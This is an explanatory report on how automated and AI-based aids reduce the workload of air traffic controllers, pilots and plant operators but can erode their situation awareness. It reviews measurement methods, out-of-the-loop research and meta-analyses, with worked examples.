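# Cognitive offloading in human-AI teams: reducing operators' workload while preserving their situation awareness

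## Workload, situation awareness and the kinds of help an aid can give

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. A shopping list reduces how much a shopper has to remember, and a satnav finds the route for a driver. People who run aircraft, power plants, control rooms and fleets of vehicles now offload much of their work onto computer systems, some of which use artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, an operator is the person responsible for a changing process, such as flying an aircraft or running a power plant. An aid is any system, AI-based or not, that does part of the operator's mental work.

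Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, judge such an aid largely by its effects on workload and situation awareness. Workload is how much of the operator's limited mental capacity the task takes up. Situation awareness is the operator's mental picture of what is present, what it means and what is likely to come next. Organisations usually install an aid to reduce workload, but situation awareness can decline at the same time, and the operator will need it if the aid is wrong or stops working.

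Suppose an air traffic controller is looking after a dozen aircraft. Two of them are cruising at 35,000 feet, one eastbound and one northbound, and their paths cross. If nobody acts, in six minutes they will pass three nautical miles apart, when the rules require at least five. The controller has an aid that could have been designed to help in any of four ways. It could highlight the two aircraft on the radar screen, show their predicted separation and the time until they pass, propose a turn (say, twenty degrees left for the northbound aircraft so that it passes behind the other), or send that turn to the cockpit itself.

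### Four stages of help

These four designs follow a scheme that most later research has used. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) simplified how a person deals with the world into four steps (taking in information, working out what it means, deciding and acting) and pointed out that a machine can take over any of them.

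| Stage | The aid in the example | What the controller still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Highlights the pair | Work out why the pair matters, choose a response, send it |
| Analysing information | Shows three miles in six minutes | Choose a response, send it |
| Selecting an action | Proposes the left turn | Check the turn, accept or change it, send it |
| Carrying out the action | Sends the turn | Notice that the aid has acted, and check that it worked |

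The highlight is a cue, a signal that points to something important without specifying an action. The proposed turn is a recommendation, a specific action or decision that the aid suggests. Much of the research on aids compares cues with recommendations.

An aid can also do more or less within a stage. When it helps to select an action, it might list every turn that would work, offer only the best one, or offer the best one and send it unless the controller objects within ten seconds. Later researchers combined the stage an aid reaches and how much it does at each stage into one quantity, the degree of automation.

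The boundaries between the categories are less clear than the table suggests. Software can only pick out this pair of aircraft by projecting their tracks forward, so the highlight already involves some analysis. The scheme works best as a description of what reaches the operator, because a controller who sees two aircraft highlighted still has to find out why.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also insisted that automation changes an operator's work as well as replacing parts of it. In the bottom row of the table, for example, an aid that sends the turn relieves the controller of choosing and transmitting it, but the controller must now supervise the aid. They therefore proposed that designers choosing a stage and level of automation first consider its effects on the operator, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then the aid's reliability and the consequences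 of its errors.

### Situation awareness and mental models

The usual definition of situation awareness is Mica Endsley's, from 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written largely with military operations in mind, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant things in the surroundings, Level 2 is comprehension of their meaning, and Level 3 is, in Endsley's words, "the projection of their status in the near future".

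At level 1, the controller has noticed both aircraft and knows their altitude, heading and speed. At level 2, the controller understands that they are converging at the same altitude and that this is a problem. At level 3, the controller expects them to pass too close in about six minutes. A controller can fail at any level, for instance by reading both altitudes correctly but never comparing them.

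An aid can supply a higher level of situation awareness directly. A controller who reads "three miles, six minutes" off the screen has a correct belief about the near future but may not know what it is based on. If the software assumes that every aircraft will hold its present altitude, and the controller has just cleared one of the two aircraft to descend, the prediction is now wrong. To recognize this, the controller needs to know how the software works in general, and this knowledge is part of a mental model.

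A mental model is lasting knowledge of how a system works, such as how fast a loaded airliner can climb, how wind affects an aircraft's track, and what the predictor leaves out. Situation awareness is knowledge of the system's current state. The National Academies describe it as knowledge that people must keep updating within more static and general mental models. An experienced controller just back from a break can have an excellent mental model but poor awareness. A trainee who can recite every altitude on the screen but doesn't know what the aircraft are likely to do next is aware of the current state but lacks a good mental model.

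An aid can also turn something operators learn once into something they have to keep track of. With a fixed division of labour, a controller learns once who sends the turns. If the aid sends only some of them, depending on the traffic, the controller has to know at any moment which pairs of aircraft it has dealt with. The National Academies point out that shifting responsibilities of this kind have to become part of situation awareness.

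*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, collects the main objections to Endsley's account. The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others object that the levels are not distinct, because expectations steer where the controller looks and what the controller sees then changes the expectations. Still others locate awareness in the whole system of people and tools, so they count the predicted separation on the screen as part of the control room's awareness, whether or not the controller could repeat it. This is a sensible way to describe a control room on a normal day, but it helps less at the return to manual control, when the operator must do the task without the aid, because the screen no longer shows the predicted separation.

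### Measuring workload

*Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) describes mental workload as the balance between a person's limited cognitive resources and the demands of the task when the person has to maintain a desired level of performance. The performance requirement matters because people can reduce their workload by doing the task less well.

Offloading shifts this balance. An air traffic controller who tilts a flight's paper strip out of its row as a reminder to return to it has offloaded some memory. Reading the predicted separation between aircraft off a screen offloads a calculation. Experimenters can measure offloading directly by counting how often people use an aid when they are free to choose. In studies of operators, they more often infer how much an aid relieves them by comparing workload with and without it.

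Researchers can measure workload through physiological signs such as heart rate, through behaviour, or by asking operators about it. A common behavioural method is to add a secondary task, such as responding to a light, and treat slow or missed responses as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity. The best-known self-report measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart first developed as a paper questionnaire in the 1980s, according to NASA.

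The operator rates six factors from 0 to 100 after doing the task. Mental demand covers thinking, deciding, remembering and searching. Physical demand covers activities such as pushing and pulling, and temporal demand is time pressure. Effort is how hard the operator had to work to reach their level of performance. Frustration runs from relaxed to stressed and annoyed. Performance is the operator's own view of how well the task went, and its scale runs from good at 0 to poor at 100. NASA warns in its manual that this order has confused some people.

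The operator also says which factors mattered. Six factors make fifteen possible pairs, and for each pair the operator picks the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. The number of times a factor wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is

$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of a factor and $w_i$ its weight. The weights always add up to 15, so $W$ also runs from 0 to 100. Here are invented ratings from the controller, with and without the display of predicted separation.

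| Factor | Weight | Rating without aid | Rating with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 50 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 70 | 60 |
| Effort | 3 | 65 | 45 |
| Performance | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Frustration | 1 | 50 | 55 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Without the aid, the weighted ratings add up to 400 + 280 + 195 + 80 + 50 + 0 = 1,005, and dividing by 15 gives a score of 67. With the aid, the sum is 740 and the score is 49.3. The display lowers the controller's workload by nearly 18 points. The separate ratings show that most of this drop comes from lower mental demand, and that frustration rises slightly.

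The weighting is the weak part of this method. Virtanen and colleagues show that an operator who compares the pairs consistently always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Operators can therefore give two factors equal weight only by making inconsistent comparisons. No factor can make up more than a third of the total weight, even if the job is almost entirely mental, and the least important factor drops out of the score. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which is known as Raw-TLX. On the ratings above that gives 52.5 and 41.7, so the controller's score now falls by about 11 points, although the ratings are the same. Virtanen and colleagues think this shortcut is justified only when the six factors matter about equally, and they recommend other weighting methods, which they tested with F/A-18 fighter pilots in simulated air combat. A reader comparing two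 experiments should at least check that both computed the score in the same way.

No version of the score can show why the work felt lighter. The controller may have stopped calculating separations and used the time to look over the rest of the traffic, or may have stopped watching closely, which also feels less mentally demanding. An operator who keeps working in that second way ends up out of the loop, no longer following the process closely enough to take over well.

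### Measuring situation awareness

The most direct way to test what operators know is to interrupt their task and ask them. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks about the situation, such as what altitude the northbound aircraft is at, which two aircraft are in conflict, and how close they will pass if nobody acts. Each question tests one of the three levels of situation awareness, and the experimenter marks the answers against the true state of the simulation.

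The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The operator gets one question at a time and may put it off until there is a free moment. The experimenter then records how accurately and quickly the operator answers. An operator who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, will answer quickly.

This difference matters for offloading because a controller who relies on the screen for the altitudes instead of memorizing them, and can find any of them in a second, will do well on SPAM and badly on SAGAT. SPAM comes closer to measuring how the controller works with the display, and SAGAT to measuring what the controller would still know without it, so which result is right depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

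*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, partly for its sensitivity, meaning the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference that theory predicted. Endsley's meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) put this at 94% for SAGAT when researchers used it as intended, against 64% for SPAM. However, Endsley designed SAGAT and so had a stake in the result. The calculation also assumes that the predicted differences were real, so a measure that correctly found no difference would score lower. Endsley also found that six of fifteen SPAM studies reported that the probes did some harm to performance or workload, while none of eleven SAGAT studies did. Other reviewers still consider SAGAT's freezes intrusive, and live air traffic cannot be frozen. There is little evidence on SAGAT's reliability, meaning whether it gives consistent results.

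The cheap alternative is to ask operators how aware they felt. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate three things after the task: the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had to give, and their understanding of the situation. The score is

$$\text{SART} = \text{understanding} - (\text{demand} - \text{supply})$$

When operators rate their own situation awareness, they can't account for what they failed to notice. A controller who never noticed a northbound aircraft has no reason to give a lower rating, and may be confident precisely because nothing alarming came to their attention. The outcome also affects ratings. If the aid quietly resolves the conflict and the shift goes smoothly, the controller may remember being more aware of the traffic than they were. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies using both SART, a self-rating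 scale, and probes found no significant correlation between them.

SART has a further problem because two of the three parts of its formula are about attention and load. An aid that lowers demand will raise the operator's SART score even if the operator understands no more than before. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty*, a simulator study of pilots with few flying hours, reports the parts separately. The average score fell by 3.43, from 21.19 on easy flights to 17.76 on difficult ones. Rated demand rose by 4.39 points and supply by 1.33, which together account for 3.06 of the drop. Rated understanding did not change significantly.

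People do have some ability to judge their own performance, though. McAnally, Morris and Best (2017), in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, had novices look for changes in a military-style tactical display. The novices missed some of the changes, but their estimates afterwards of how likely they were to have been right matched their actual performance reasonably well. However, they had been looking for a change and had just answered a question about one, whereas a controller absorbed in another part of the screen gets no such prompt.

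A falling TLX workload score is poor evidence that a particular operator's situation awareness has improved, even before an aid takes over some of the monitoring. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) tested people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task for a space station. On average, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But 30% of the participants showed no correlation between awareness and workload, whether workload was measured by ratings or by a secondary task, and another 50% showed a correlation on only one of these measures.

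### How strongly awareness goes with performance

Situation awareness is worth preserving only if it is related to how well people perform. Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies from 2000 to 2024. They found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. They also examined seven factors that might influence awareness, and the type of task had the strongest link to it.

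An earlier meta-analysis by Bakdash and five co-authors (2021), covering 678 effects from 77 papers, found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and psychologists conventionally call about 0.3 medium. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that awareness accounts for, about 7%. If awareness and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58 in every 100 operators with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50 by chance. The plausible range for individual effects was wide, from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness seems to matter a great deal in some settings and hardly at all in others.

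The National Academies call situation awareness critical to effective performance and cite Endsley's meta-analysis, which found it predictive in 47 studies. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the papers behind that result. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that reached or approached statistical significance, and the average of her figures was 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average dropped to 0.29.

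The filter was bound to have this effect, because the typical study had 24 participants, and in a sample that small a correlation has to be at least about 0.34 to be significant on the usual one-sided test. An average of only the significant results from such studies will therefore be at least about 0.34. Endsley also counted a paper as fully supporting the link if at least one of its correlations was significant. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, a single test is significant about 41% of the time, so a paper with three independent tests has a chance of $1 - (1 - 0.41)^3$, or roughly 80%, of being counted as full support.

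Endsley justified the filter by pointing out that not all awareness is relevant to all measures of performance. For example, knowing the altitude of an aircraft that is about to leave the sector does not help a controller separate two others that are converging. But researchers have to choose the relevant questions before they see the results. If they treat only the questions with significant results as relevant, no data could count against the theory.

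Even a sound correlation between what controllers know and how well they perform doesn't show that the knowledge improves performance. Skilled controllers may both know more and perform better, with the knowledge contributing little to their performance. Performance could also affect knowledge, since a controller who resolves conflicts early has a quieter sector, which is easier to keep in mind.

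While an aid that sends the turns is working properly, the two aircraft stay apart whether or not the controller knows about them. Performance is excellent whatever the controller's awareness, so a study that measures only those hours will find a weak correlation between the two. The controller's knowledge still matters because it makes a difference when the aid misses a pair. Even so, designers should take seriously the caution from Bakdash and co-authors that a change that improves situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. To find out whether an aid has taken away anything operators need, experimenters have to vary what the aid does, measure what the operators know, and then make the aid fail while the operators are still responsible for the traffic.

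## How handing over mental work weakens the operator's picture

An air traffic controller who works without an aid finds conflicts by comparing altitudes, headings and speeds across the screen. While comparing two aircraft, the controller may also notice a third climbing towards the same level, and remember it. If an aid proposes a turn for each conflict, the controller only has to read, check and send the proposal. The controller makes fewer comparisons, so notices and remembers less of the other traffic. The controller uses the time saved for other work, such as handling a pilot's request for a different route. Traffic flows as well as before, or better, while the aid is working. If the aid stops, the controller has to work out what a dozen aircraft are doing while they keep moving.

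Operators who have been supervising an aid tend to take over more slowly, or less well, than operators who have been doing the task themselves. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It is not inevitable, since a controller, for example, might use the saved time to study the traffic.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic early account of the problem and deals mainly with industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers may automate a plant because they regard operators as unreliable, and then leave the operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. One of these tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. The plant probably needs unusual actions at that moment, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has taken away the practice that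 keeps operators skilled.

Bainbridge also described how good operators controlling a plant keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than a list of readings. For example, they remember that a tank will be full in twenty minutes and which valve they will open then. This picture takes time to build up, so operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic control gets no such preparation.

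Telling operators to watch more carefully doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators can rely on alarms instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers can make operators write readings in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

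She bases her argument on other people's studies, one of which complicates it. Johannsen and Rouse asked pilots how deeply they had planned ahead. In abnormal environmental conditions, pilots reported less planning with the autopilot on, presumably because it was handling the conditions. In emergencies with the aircraft itself, they reported more planning with the autopilot on, and the researchers suggested that it had left them free to think. An aid may therefore weaken the operator's picture less when it handles a different problem from the one the operator needs to understand.

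### Four routes out of the loop

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) distinguishes several causes of these problems, which act at different speeds.

| Route | What changes | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Passive processing | The operator checks the aid's answers instead of working them out | Within minutes |
| Trust | The operator checks less because the aid has been reliable | Within minutes, and it can grow for years |
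| Lost feedback | The aid removes or hides signs the operator would have used | As soon as the aid takes over |
| Skill decay | The operator gets out of practice | Over months or longer |

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) provides the best-known evidence for passive processing. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task, with or without an expert system (software that applies rules taken from human experts). The experiment compared five levels of control: participants decided alone, decided with the system's advice, approved the system's choice before it took effect, could veto that choice, or had no say. The experimenters measured situation awareness and then made the expert system fail, so that participants had to decide for themselves.

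Participants were less aware of the situation when they used the system than when they decided alone, but keeping some control reduced this loss. They perceived the basic facts about as well with the system as without it (level 1 of situation awareness) but understood less of what those facts meant for their task (level 2). After the failure, low awareness was associated with slower decisions.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Their results fit this explanation better than they fit the others. Participants who had stopped looking at the screen would have missed the basic facts too, and one experiment is too short for anyone to lose a skill. But this inference relies on elimination, because the experiment did not directly measure how actively participants were thinking.

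A later experiment shows that handing over a decision does not always weaken the operator's awareness. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty students eliminated coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, with the computer taking over different parts of the job. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected among the options, perhaps because students had more time to look around when they didn't have to choose each target. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, and the students had to return to manual control for a minute each time. They recovered worse when the computer had been carrying out the actions. However, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments later found that awareness generally falls as the degree of automation rises.

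Trust works differently, because operators who trust an aid may not look at all. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes the definition of this complacency used by American aviation's incident reporting system: "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Kaber and Endsley's example is a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing enough lift at low speed, and the warning system they relied on failed. It stayed silent, as a working system does when the aircraft is ready for take-off, so the crew could not tell that it had failed without checking the flaps themselves.

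This kind of trust is hard to train away because it is often reasonable. An operator who checks a reliable aid a thousand times without finding an error learns that checking is rarely useful, and has other work to do. Kaber and Endsley accordingly associate complacency with highly reliable automation.

Without feedback, even an attentive operator can miss a problem. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in the 1980s. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, which hid the growing problem from the pilot until the corrections stopped. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way. She recommended that automation monitor for unusual changes as well as correct them, and that its own failures be obvious.

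Skill decay mainly affects the operator's abilities and mental model. An operator with decayed skills may understand the situation fully and still handle it badly. Bainbridge argued that operators who had only been monitoring would lose their fine control and timing. They would then overcorrect and struggle to tell whether an odd reading came from a fault or from their own last action. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills.

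She had no measurements of skill over months, and later evidence only partly supports her. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Their hand flying was mostly intact even when they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using an AI aid that points out growths. The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

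### What people remember of work they hand over

Psychologists had a separate reason to expect people to remember less when they process information passively. In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf asked people either to read pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or to produce the second word themselves from the first word and an initial letter. People remembered the words they had produced better than those they had read. A 2007 meta-analysis of 86 studies found that this generation effect averaged 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 66th percentile. A controller who works out a turn, rather than reading a proposed one, is in roughly the position of someone who produces the word rather than reading it.

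In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) defined offloading broadly enough to include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture, and reviewed what leads people to offload and its effects. The immediate benefits can be large. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), setting reminders can cut memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more.

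People who offload memory work can finish a task faster but remember less of it later. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, had students copy patterns of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so students could either memorize several pictures at once or keep looking back, which offloads the memory work onto the screen. For half of the 172 students in the first experiment, the window with the original took two seconds to open. These students looked at it 2.3 times per pattern. The others, who had no delay, looked 3.6 times, finished each pattern faster (49 seconds against 55, not counting the delays) and were just as accurate. But in a surprise test afterwards, they put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, against 7.1 for the students who had looked back less.

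In a third experiment, with 172 new students, Grinschgl and colleagues forced half of them to copy one picture at a time, which is as much offloading as the task allows. They told half of each group about the memory test in advance.

| | Pictures placed correctly in the test (of 12) | Seconds per pattern while copying |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, not told of the test | 4.7 | 43 |
| Free to choose, told of the test | 5.2 | 45 |
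| One picture at a time, not told | 1.8 | 35 |
| One picture at a time, told | 4.2 | 45 |

The warning almost eliminated the harm to memory from forced offloading, although the warned students still recognised somewhat fewer pictures than those who could choose. They also took about ten seconds longer per pattern than the students who did not expect a test, which seems to have cancelled out the time saved by offloading. Operators resemble the warned students because they know they may have to take over. However, an organisation that installs an aid so that each operator can handle more traffic is planning to fill that extra time with other work.

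Simply trusting that a record will be available can weaken memory, even when people do the same task. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, had students type lists of words into a computer. The students could consult their first two lists during recall, and so learned to rely on them. The third list had 48 words from eight categories. Half of the students knew in advance that they would not be able to consult it, and the other half found out only at the test. Both groups typed every word, but those who had expected to consult the list recalled fewer, by more than two standard deviations in each of two experiments with 40 students. They also recognised 68% of the words, against about 85% for the others, and were about twice as likely to say they had seen a word that was not on the list.

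The students who trusted the list also remembered less about how the words belonged together. They recalled words from fewer categories and were less likely to recall related words one after another. A similar loss would matter to operators, who have to connect facts to understand a situation. An air traffic controller, for example, has to compare one aircraft's altitude with another's. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that people still remembered how words were related after offloading them. Their lists had 10 to 15 words on a single theme, which are easier to connect than 48 words in random order. Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest this as one possible explanation for the different results.

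There is also some evidence that people can use the capacity they save for other things. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* (2025) summarises work by Storm and Stone, who found that saving one list of words on a computer made it easier to learn the next. A controller might use the freed capacity to follow the rest of the traffic or to take an unrelated phone call.

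None of these experiments involved a changing situation. A controller gains nothing from remembering where every aircraft was an hour ago, and forgetting old positions may even help. The experiments show that people take in less when they expect a tool to keep the information. How much this hurts an operator depends on whether the missing information still matters when the tool fails and how quickly the operator can find it elsewhere.

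### Markers on the airspeed dial

Pilots offload some of the most safety-critical numbers in a flight while staying aware of them. As an airliner slows for landing, the crew must extend the slats and flaps in stages, because each wing shape has its own minimum safe speed. These speeds also depend on the aircraft's weight, so they differ from one landing to the next. Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, described how MD-80 crews handle these changing speeds, drawing on more than a hundred flights he observed in various airliners.

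About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a panel and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128. The crew put the card where both can see it, and each pilot sets four small markers on the edge of an airspeed dial to these speeds. Later, when the needle gets close to a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next slat or flap setting.

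The pilots no longer have to remember 177 or find it on the scale, because they can see how close the needle is to the marker. They have found a similar use for another marker, which shows the target speed. It is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The engineers chose the width for other reasons.

The markers store a speed, but the pilots still compare it with the aircraft's speed and decide when to act. They also set the markers themselves, on an instrument they have to watch anyway. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the expert system took over the comparing and deciding. This difference probably matters more than how much mental effort each tool saves. But Hutchins described a procedure and did not test it. He noted that the pilots had many chances to learn the speeds while setting the markers, and that he could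 not tell from his observations how well or for how long they remembered them.

### Awareness in one head or across the cockpit

Hutchins drew the more radical conclusion that the cockpit as a whole, including pilots, card and dials, remembers the speeds. In his view, it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, because they do not improve the pilots' memory. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a later reply, calls this approach an advance over studies of individual pilots but argues that it still falls short of describing how crew and cockpit work together.

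Neville Stanton and colleagues applied similar thinking to situation awareness in 2006. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools, and one part can make up for what another lacks. Endsley's definition places awareness in a person's mind, so information on a dial doesn't count as awareness until someone has taken it in. The two views differ partly over what "awareness" should mean, but they also suggest different predictions about failures.

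Suppose the speed markers on the captain's dial slip during the approach. A captain who remembers none of the speeds could still restore the markers in seconds, because the card listing the speeds is in view and the other pilot's dial has the same settings. It therefore seems more useful here to treat awareness as spread across the cockpit than to place it in the captain's head, where the outcome should depend largely on the captain's memory. SAGAT blanks the screens, so it would make the crew look less prepared than they are.

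The controller whose aid stops proposing turns is in a worse position. The screen still shows where the aircraft are, but it may not show which conflicts the aid had found or what it was about to propose. Unless a colleague has been following the same traffic, the controller has to reconstruct this, and how long that takes depends on what the controller already understands. Endsley's view fits this case better, as does her finding with Kiris that people with low awareness made decisions more slowly. A designer who takes the distributed view could still help by listing open conflicts on a separate display that keeps working when the aid fails.

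Either kind of awareness is less likely to help when a tool keeps working but holds the wrong information. If a pilot opens the booklet at the wrong weight, the card, the spoken speeds and the markers on both dials will all match. Hutchins describes two ways for the crew to catch the mistake. Either pilot can compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the panel a few inches away, or may know from experience that the speeds look wrong for an aircraft this heavy. Both checks depend on someone having a reason to doubt the card. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* found that people rarely noticed when experimenters had added an item to their saved list, and that they often later remembered the item as part of the original list.

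## Whether more automation always costs awareness

When an aid took over choosing among options, awareness fell in Endsley and Kiris's experiment but rose in Endsley and Kaber's. Experiments like these are small, so their results will sometimes differ by chance. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 such experiments to look for a general pattern.

Researchers have tested an idea that Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, a name that refers to taller trees falling harder. If the idea is right, then as an aid takes over more of a task, operators should perform better and have less work while it is running. They should also lose more situation awareness, and perform worse when the aid fails and they return to manual control.

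### Putting aids in order

Onnasch and her co-authors ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation, without measuring how much the aids differed in degree. For an air traffic controller, an aid that proposes a turn ranks above one that only shows the predicted separation between two aircraft, because it reaches a later stage. An aid that sends its proposed turn unless the controller objects ranks higher still.

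This method can't rank every pair of aids. Suppose one aid finds every conflict in the sector and sorts them by urgency, but never suggests a turn. Another leaves the controller to find the conflicts and then lists a few possible turns. The first does more of the analysis, while the second helps at a later stage, and there is no agreed scale for deciding which is more automated. None of the 18 experiments compared aids that differed in this way.

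Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the ranking works in a real plant, where many automatic devices act at once. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes a 1998 simulator experiment for which process experts had classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce this classification from records of the automatic devices, for example by adding up how long each kind had been active. The result depended on the formula they used, and almost any classification was possible.

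Airlines have had similar trouble ranking levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had given their pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Several of these airlines dropped it because pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle in ways that don't fit a single scale. The ranking makes more sense when an experimenter changes only one aid, as in most of the pooled experiments.

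### Turning experiments into ranks

Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and her co-authors could not average effect sizes in the usual way. They recorded only which differences were statistically significant and turned these into ranks. Here is how the method would work for an invented experiment with three aids for air traffic controllers.

| What the aid does | Rank by degree of automation | Average time to resolve a conflict | Rank by performance |
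|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the two aircraft | 1 | 40 seconds | 1.5 |
| Also shows their predicted separation | 2 | 36 seconds | 1.5 |
| Also proposes a turn | 3 | 24 seconds | 3 |

Controllers with the proposed turn are significantly faster than both other groups, so they get the top rank for performance. The other two groups differ by four seconds, which is not significant in this example, so they share ranks 1 and 2 and each gets 1.5.

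Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from +1, when they put everything in the same order, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, the researcher takes every possible pair of aids and checks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. The version that allows for ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $C$ the number in the same order in both rankings, $D$ the number in opposite orders, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the number of ties in each ranking. Three aids make three pairs. The proposed turn beats both other aids in both rankings, so $C$ is 2 and $D$ is 0. The remaining pair is tied on performance, so $T_2$ is 1, and

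$$\tau = \frac{2 - 0}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \approx 0.82$$

If all three aids then stop working, the controllers who had been receiving proposed turns are significantly slower than the others. The performance ranking reverses, and tau for return to manual control is −0.82.

This method discards a lot of information. Tau would still be 0.82 if the proposed turn had saved two seconds instead of twelve, as long as the difference was significant. With more participants, the four-second difference might also have become significant, which would have raised tau to 1 even though the aids were no better. If none of the differences is significant, the study counts as zero, whether the aids had equal effects or the experiment was too small to detect a difference. An experiment with only two aids can only produce a tau of −1, 0 or +1, so a tau of 1 does not necessarily mean a large effect.

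### What the averages show

Onnasch and her co-authors calculated a tau for each measure in each study and averaged them, giving every study equal weight. The last three columns count the studies in which each measure went up, showed no clear change or went down as the degree of automation rose.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau | Up | No clear change | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
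| Performance on return to manual control | 9 | −.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Operators' ratings of workload | 12 | −.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The benefit while the aid is working is clear, since an average this large would have a probability below .001 if there were no relationship. For return to manual control the probability is .03. For situation awareness it is almost exactly .05, the usual limit for significance, and that is on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

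The workload result is weaker than the meta-analysis reports. Its test statistic of −1.284 gives a p-value of about .11 for twelve studies, not the published .056. Operators rated their workload lower in half the studies, but the average difference could easily be due to chance.

Onnasch and her co-authors measured awareness using freeze-probe tests of what operators knew, such as SAGAT, but they also included SART ratings and certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice or missing an event that the aid had not announced. A controller who knows where every aircraft is can still follow a bad recommendation because they didn't compare it with the traffic. Counting this mistake as lost awareness partly assumes what the analysis was meant to test. SART biases the results in the other direction, because its scores are higher when demand is low.

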